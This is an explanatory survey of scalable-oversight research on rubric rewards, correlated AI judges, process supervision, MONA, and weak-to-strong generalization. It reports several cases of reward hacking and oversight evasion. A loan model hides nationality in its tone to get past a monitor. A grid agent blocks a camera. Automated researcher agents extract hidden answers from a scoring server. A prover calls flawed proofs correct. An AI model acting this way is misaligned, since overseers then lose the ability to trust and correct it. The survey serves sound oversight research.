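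A stronger verifier didn't correct the rubrics. When the frontier models judged with the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger verifier on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. A grader can check such a criterion by finding the sentence that includes it. To check that an answer "contains nothing misleading", the grader has to consider the whole answer, and nobody can list in advance every way it might mislead. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that if people leave one aspect of the work out of the evaluation, training may change that aspect in any direction.

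Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to score well with a fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for signs of exploits such as flattery and self-praise during training. With all of these methods, someone still has to notice when a criterion is missing.

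### How errors add up

When an overseer splits a judgement into parts, she needs to be right about all of them. If she divides a report into 20 parts and judges each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the probability that all 20 judgements are correct is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The effect of the errors depends on how she combines the judgements. If she accepts a report only when every part passes, her check is very sound but not very complete, because she accepts fewer than 1% of reports with one flawed part and 82% of reports with none.

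More levels make the problem worse unless the smaller judgements are more reliable. If she splits each of the 20 parts into 20 again, she has 400 judgements, and at 99% accuracy they are all correct less than 2% of the time. To get back to an 82% chance of getting them all right, she would need about 99.95% accuracy on each judgement. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one model's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training can correct them.

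An obvious remedy is to have three judges assess each part and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes:

| Judges for each part, each 99% accurate | All 20 verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| One | 82% |
| Three, with independent errors | 99.4% |
| Three, with half of each judge's errors shared by all | 90% |
| Three, with all errors shared | 82% |

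In the third row, even a hundred judges would leave the figure at about 90%, because voting cannot remove an error that every judge makes. If a judge's errors are instead all in a few badly misunderstood reports, more than 82% of reports have no errors in their verdicts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

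*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but found similar overlap on other tasks.

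Choosing better or more varied judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors overlapped even with those of a different type of model built for making decisions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that averaging scores reduces each judge's individual errors but not the errors the judges share.

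An AI critic may also make human reviewers' errors more alike. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is too little data to establish an effect, but if sharing a critique does make reviewers' ratings more similar, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

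### An experiment with judges who saw one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each of them saw only one step, a method called *factored evaluation*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to hold, without reading the review. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

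The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Estimates for the same step varied widely, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. With settings chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances low, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, not much better than guessing.

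With one of these settings, the method wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no single quotation showed it. Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections in words and making each step simpler. The arguments were small and the judges were people, so the experiment doesn't show how well current models would handle longer arguments.

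### What another level cannot supply

Recursion can make a property checkable if the property breaks down into questions that people can settle. Nobody can read a million lines of code in an afternoon, but assistants may be able to reduce "this program never deletes a record" to a series of small claims that people can confirm. Recursion doesn't help with the three-year forecast, because the forecasts it breaks down into, of storage prices, order volumes and staff costs, are also about the future. As in a debate, an assistant can't supply the forecast's outcome, or show from the memo alone whether the system ran the tests.

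Splitting a question can also become circular. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking an AI how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may require help with difficult economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

If no judgement at the lowest level depends on a property, training doesn't directly reward the first assistant for detecting it. The assistant may still learn to detect it by generalization, but people can't confirm that it has, even with a second assistant trained the same way. A model may also be right for reasons it can't explain. Leike considers a program that relies on a number being prime, but the model can't give evidence that it is. An assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the overseer then has to reject the program even if it works. She avoids trusting an unsupported claim, but may have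 to use a much slower program.

Leike also describes a system that predicts the body's reactions well enough to design a new drug but can't explain why the drug works. People with equally capable assistants couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without testing it on patients, and a trial could end before slow side effects appeared. He writes that recursive reward modelling wouldn't work well for such drugs unless developers had enough margin for error to train on what happened to the people who took them.

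## Process supervision

Training a drug-designing model on what happened to patients would be *outcome supervision*, which rewards only the final result. *Process supervision* rewards the steps that lead to it. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and answers 1/4. The answer is right, so outcome supervision gives full reward and makes the model more likely to cross out digits again. The same step would turn 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. An overseer who rewards steps can reject the crossing out without knowing that 16/64 equals 1/4.

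She no longer needs the outcome, but she has to judge each step before she knows how it turns out. With the database memo, she could decide today whether it is sensible to assume that order volumes will keep growing at their recent rate, instead of waiting three years to see the savings. For some tasks, judging the steps is harder than measuring the outcome. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of laying out a computer chip. Measuring a layout's area and power consumption is fairly easy, but rewarding each design decision would take detailed expertise.

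### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on final answers alone and another to imitate complete human solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then checked solutions with correct final answers for faulty steps.

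| Training | How they picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

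Training on answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as process supervision and needed far fewer labels, but it left more faulty reasoning. One solution correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a fault, and 31.7% if one was enough.

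The reward model trained on answer labels matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other domains, a bad step may improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings from them.

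Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4 and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a solution with *T* steps was the probability that they were all correct,

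*p_1* × *p_2* × … × *p_T*,

so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. For each of 500 test problems, the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

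That comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on identical data, using their large step-trained model instead of humans to supply the labels. Step labels again produced the better reward model. They did not then use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly against a step-level reward model can exploit its systematic errors and score better without reasoning better.

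### Scoring a step by where it leads

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so many developers label them automatically. They take a solution up to step *t*, have a model finish it *K* times, and compare the endings with the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of the label. The soft version is

*y_t* = (number of continuations that reach the right answer)/*K*,

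and the hard version is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

Researchers also use "process supervision" for scoring a step by how often the model's continuations from it reach the correct answer. This still relies on ground truth, because someone has to know the answer. The score also measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it is correct. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is invalid, but it gets a top score because almost every continuation will end in the correct answer, 1/4. A correct step gets a low score if it leads into a long calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

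*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labeling a step by how often completions from it reach the correct answer typically trained worse reward models than using labels from people or from a language model that judged the steps directly. In many existing step-level reward models, the lowest score in a solution tended to fall on the final answer, which suggests that the models had shifted toward scoring outcomes instead of steps.

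### Finding the first wrong step

A more direct test of a step-level checker is whether it can find the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by open models, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% of those to school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level problems. A right answer is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. The reward model in Uesato and colleagues' study learned to judge steps from final answers alone, but it was trained on easy problems.

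The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, so a checker that accepts everything scores zero. A reward model trained on automatic labels from continuations averaged 31.5, and one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels averaged 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only prompted to look for the error, averaged 87.9.

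Newer models write solutions that are harder to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 checkers on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to open-ended olympiad problems. A specialised reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same kind of task in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. Weaker checkers approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it recognised about 98% of the correct steps but only 14% of the wrong ones. All these checkers are more than a year old, and both checkers and the models they check have improved since then.

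This work is slow for people. Labelling the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Zheng and colleagues' experts had doctoral-level training but still hesitated over the harder problems until they received reference solutions. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed. The labellers in Uesato's and Pandit's studies also had reference solutions, so none of the three studies shows how well people judge steps in attempts at unsolved problems.

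*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows how far a developer can get without an answer key. Its verifier, which learned from experts' scores, gives a whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to declare its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The developers therefore had it submit an assessment with each proof, and set the reward to

*R* = 0.76*R_Y* + 0.24*R_Z*,

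where *R_Y* is the verifier's score for the proof and *R_Z* measures how accurate the self-assessment is. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits the flaws, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the verifier misses a flaw, however, a false claim of correctness can earn 1 as well.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

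Research mathematics is harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker on 21 proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. The checker confirmed all but three of the valid proofs. But the study also found that language models that lack knowledge of the field readily accept false proofs written in a formal style. Checking proofs in Lean would avoid this problem.

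### Outside mathematics

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, conclude that the evidence for step-level reward models still comes mainly from mathematics and code. Since 2025, researchers have built versions for medicine and science, and *BioPRM* (2026) adds one for biological laboratory protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers answers based on retrieved documents, where the checker must judge both whether each step follows logically and whether the documents support it.

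Some labelling rules limit process supervision to steps a reader can check quickly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, includes an instruction to mark a step as bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references, even if the step is correct. This keeps the labels reliable, but a model trained on them may learn to avoid correct steps that are hard to check.

When an agent acts in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate the action's value from its eventual outcome. For example, if an agent restarts a server while looking for a fault, they may judge the restart by whether the agent ended up fixing the fault. This is another use of the continuation method, which doesn't help an overseer who can't tell whether the final result is good.

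### Approval before the outcome

An overseer can instead reward a step only if she thinks beforehand that it is a good idea, and ignore what happens next. Scoring each step isn't enough to achieve this, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

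*r_i* + E[*r_i+1* + … + *r_T*],

where *r_i* is the immediate reward and E means the expected value. MONA favours the action that maximises

*r_i* + *A_i*,

where *A_i* is the overseer's own estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step. But if an early action secretly makes later rewards easier to collect, those rewards no longer reinforce it.

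Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA and the same grading, it earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

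In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. No summary looked biased by itself. The researchers confirmed the effect by changing only the nationality and comparing the decisions. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

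The monitor's penalty seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gained 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Even if this takes 30 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.30 points and gains 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning finds this strategy. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference between the two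 agents.

The protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed model made from each summary, the hidden signalling came back. They point out that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

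MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### What overseers give up

An agent that needs approval in advance can't easily learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Overseers who scored moves beforehand would have discouraged it. In Go this would only do harm, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, a baffling action with a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the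 overseer can't tell which.

However, approval doesn't limit the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as a human expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to get by taking over after that action. They still didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

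Paul Christiano described the same trade-off in response to Leike's 2022 essay. He prefers that overseers evaluate proposed actions before they are run rather than judge them by their outcomes. This reduces performance when AI systems know more than overseers about an action's consequences, but rewarding outcomes gives a capable system a reason to seize control of the sensors or the reward itself. He thought process-based feedback was roughly competitive in most domains at the time, but that it could fall behind quickly as systems improved.

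A wide performance gap would also worry him because it would suggest that the system understands things about the world that its overseers don't, which raises the risk that it is deceiving them. He expected developers to mix the two kinds of feedback and adjust the balance as they learned what was risky. He wrote this before agents could work unaided for hours, so the gap may already be wider on long tasks.

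### When every step looks right

A chain of valid steps can start from a false premise. If a solution gives *x* = 2 where the right value is 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless. Zheng and colleagues avoid having to judge the later steps by asking only for the earliest error, while Pandit and colleagues count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. Both rules work when the mistake can be found by reading the solution, but not when the premise is a false claim about an outside fact, such as the vendor's archive price.

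Individually reasonable steps can also add up to something the overseer would have refused. An agent might request access to another database each day for ten days, with a good reason every time, and end up able to read all the company's records. Syed and colleagues note that success on locally checkable steps doesn't show that a reward model can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

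A model's written steps may not be the ones that produced its answer, so rewarding them may only teach it to write steps that people like. This matters less when the steps are actions, because an overseer who approves or rejects a file deletion judges the deletion itself, whatever reasoning the model gives.

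## Weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer labels what she can, gets some of it wrong, and relies on the strong model to extend the right rule to the cases she can't judge. This doesn't make the output any easier to check, whereas debate, recursive reward modelling and process supervision give her something she can judge, such as a disputed claim, a bug report or a single step.

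The engineering manager, for example, could label a few thousand old patches as safe or unsafe and train a strong model on her labels. During pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, the model may already have learned what makes a patch lose data. If so, it only has to learn from her labels to apply that concept. But the labels also fit a second concept, "what this manager would call safe". Both concepts fit the labels she got right, but only the second fits the ones she got wrong. The approach works to the extent that the model learns to apply the first.

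### A small model in place of the overseer

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained this model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with the true answers, then had it label the other half. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the true answers to measure how well it could do the task, and called its score the strong ceiling.

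Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor)/(strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, then

PGR = (80 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 2/3.

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. The score doesn't show which mistakes remain. In this example the student still makes 20 mistakes in 100, compared with 10 for the ceiling model. If the extra ten are all in the supervisor's blind spots, they are the ones an overseer is least likely to notice.

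The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Recovery depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Recovery with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
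| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences |

The poor result in the last row matters most for safety because RLHF relies on such predictions. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) took it as some evidence that RLHF won't keep working once models are much more capable than the people who rate their outputs. He added that this is an argument by analogy, since people aren't small models.

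The largest improvement on the language benchmarks came from training the student partly on its own opinions. For each example, the training target became

(1 − *α*) × (supervisor's label) + *α* × (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1),

with *α* as high as 0.75. If the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can go on disagreeing. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, and sometimes did harm, when the two models were close in size.

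The students may have done better because their pretraining text probably included questions much like those in the benchmarks, with answers written by people. No such answers exist for questions that people can't work out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing image models that had never seen a labelled picture. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a student that reached 64.2%, which is 41.5% of the way from the classifier's accuracy to the student's ceiling of 74.9%. This is evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that the student was never explicitly taught, though people can easily name the objects in photographs.

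### Which mistakes a student copies

Let *ε*(*x*) be the probability that the supervisor mislabels a case of kind *x*. A student with plenty of data that fits the labels as well as possible will give each kind of case its most common label, which is correct exactly when

*ε*(*x*) < 1/2.

Two supervisors who are each wrong 20% of the time can produce students of different accuracy. The first makes errors at random, so *ε*(*x*) = 0.2 for every kind of case. The most common label is then always right, and the student can reach 100%. The second is wrong about every report that quotes an invented statistic, and only about those, which make up a fifth of the cases. For these reports *ε*(*x*) = 1, and the student that fits her labels best is wrong about all of them. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as hers, so its PGR is zero. Training on approval makes flaws that fool the supervisor in this way more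 common.

Burns and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When the same rate of errors came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the errors exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method.

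In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human overseers. The students' pretraining had not taught them to predict the mistakes of small language models, but it did include an enormous amount of text by people. A future model may easily predict what a person would say, including the person's mistakes.

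An accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student copies the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. For instance, a student that can only fit straight lines will copy a supervisor's wrong slope but smooth over its wiggles. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when the supervisors' larger errors follow a pattern it can represent.

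Collecting more labels from the weak supervisor can also reduce the student's accuracy. A student with unlimited data and enough training would reproduce the supervisor perfectly and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues saw this begin when the gap between the models was large. Accuracy rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery on the language benchmarks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the true answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (a 2025 theoretical paper) also warns against training the strong model for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the gap in ability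 was wide.

### From easy cases to hard ones

An overseer can avoid teaching a model her blind spots by labelling only the cases she is sure about. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. The manager would train the model only on short patches that she fully understands, and then use it to judge long ones. Her labels would contain no systematic errors for the model to copy. But the model could still learn "what this manager would call safe" instead of "safe", because the two are the same on the easy patches.

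Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. The models improved on average, often on puzzles well above the difficulty they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

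In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which such methods fail. Their easy-to-hard method used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material.

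One test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, although its training had nothing to do with computer security. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67%. Methods that learned from the unlabelled commands scored at most 75% with either model when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they would be in most real logs.

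Another test used public statements that had been checked for accuracy. Canavan and colleagues wanted the labels to reflect factual correctness, but almost every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. This is probably because political leaning is more *salient* (it stands out more in the model's internal representation). The probe picked up the wrong concept when the subject changed, even though it was trained on correct labels.

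The methods also failed to show when a question had no answer. On a mix of school mathematics and political value judgements, their confidence was about as high for the value judgements as for the mathematics, so an overseer couldn't use it to separate the claims a model can settle from those it can't. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues used to train their student models, and some of its datasets were artificial.

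### Elicitation without labels

If people's labels carry their blind spots, a developer might do better with no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false by searching for the labels that fit together best. For a set of labels *D*, the score is

*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log P(*y_i* | *x_i*, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

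where *x_i* is a claim, *y_i* is its label and *α* is a weight. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. The second term penalises labels that can't all be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. Without it, the search could settle on calling everything true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradiction this causes, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

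| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true answers) |
| Is this answer a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true answers) |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per pair) |

They also used the method at a much larger scale, to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet with no human preference labels. A separate reward model gave it about the same average score as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

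The method can't elicit a preference that isn't part of the model's own standards. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to judge which of two poems was better. Its labels agreed with their preference no more often than chance, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. An overseer whose standards differ from the model's would have the same problem without knowing it, because the labels would be coherent but reflect somebody else's standards. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model has understood a written principle as they meant it. That check requires the human judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

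### Automated researchers take up the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents researched weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, a place to run experiments and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred.

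Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, vaguely worded starting direction helped a great deal. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

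One of the agents' methods treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples from signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then combines the label with the strong model's prediction using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result, and repeats the estimate with the improved student. This method scored 0.78.

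The agents' results held up only partly in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline there. The researchers also transferred a second method, which recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. When they tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's opinions too crudely. They tested only one method at that scale, so the result doesn't rule out the others.

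The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which model had written each program and which models tended to be right. Some trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others extracted the answers from the server by changing one true-or-false prediction at a time, since a rise in the score revealed that the new answer was correct.

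Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and code, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. The agents could also query the chat test set without limit, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, and the scores on the other two tasks are better evidence of what the method can do.

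A follow-up closed some of these loopholes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. The agents never saw the test questions or an additional benchmark for each behaviour, and a second model read their code before each run. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The researchers chose these ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks for them already existed.

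### Measuring success without the answers

Every PGR comes from a task with known answers. Experimenters need correct answers to train the ceiling model, and more of them to score all three models. They have no such answers for a property that nobody can check. The automated researchers depended on the answers even more, because they improved their methods by repeatedly checking a score computed from them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on generalization for properties that nobody can check have to predict how well it will work, because they can't measure it.

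She might hope to judge from unlabelled data, for example by checking how often the student disagrees with its supervisor. Li and Cai show that this can fail, with an example in which two different sets of true answers fit everything she can observe, including both models' predictions on unlimited data. Training the student on the supervisor's labels cuts the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 if the first set is right, but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 if the second is. With a few true labels, she could tell which set is right. *Trust Functions* (2026) also uses a small set of true labels, to train a filter that decides which of the weak supervisor's labels to keep. Neither method helps with a property for which no true labels exist.

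To test whether a method can take a model past what people can judge, experimenters can choose a task that is hard for the overseer and keep the known answers from her. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked people which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. A model trained on its own labels got 79.7% right, and one trained on the true answers got 80.5%. This is evidence that such a method can work. But the bloggers had stated their gender, and a model that has read millions of blogs could have learned from them how men and women write. Whether a plan for aligning a future AI system is sound isn't recorded anywhere, so success on the blogs is weak evidence that the method would work for judging such plans. Experts could supply the hidden answers for harder tasks, but Leike points out that eventually no expert will be good enough.

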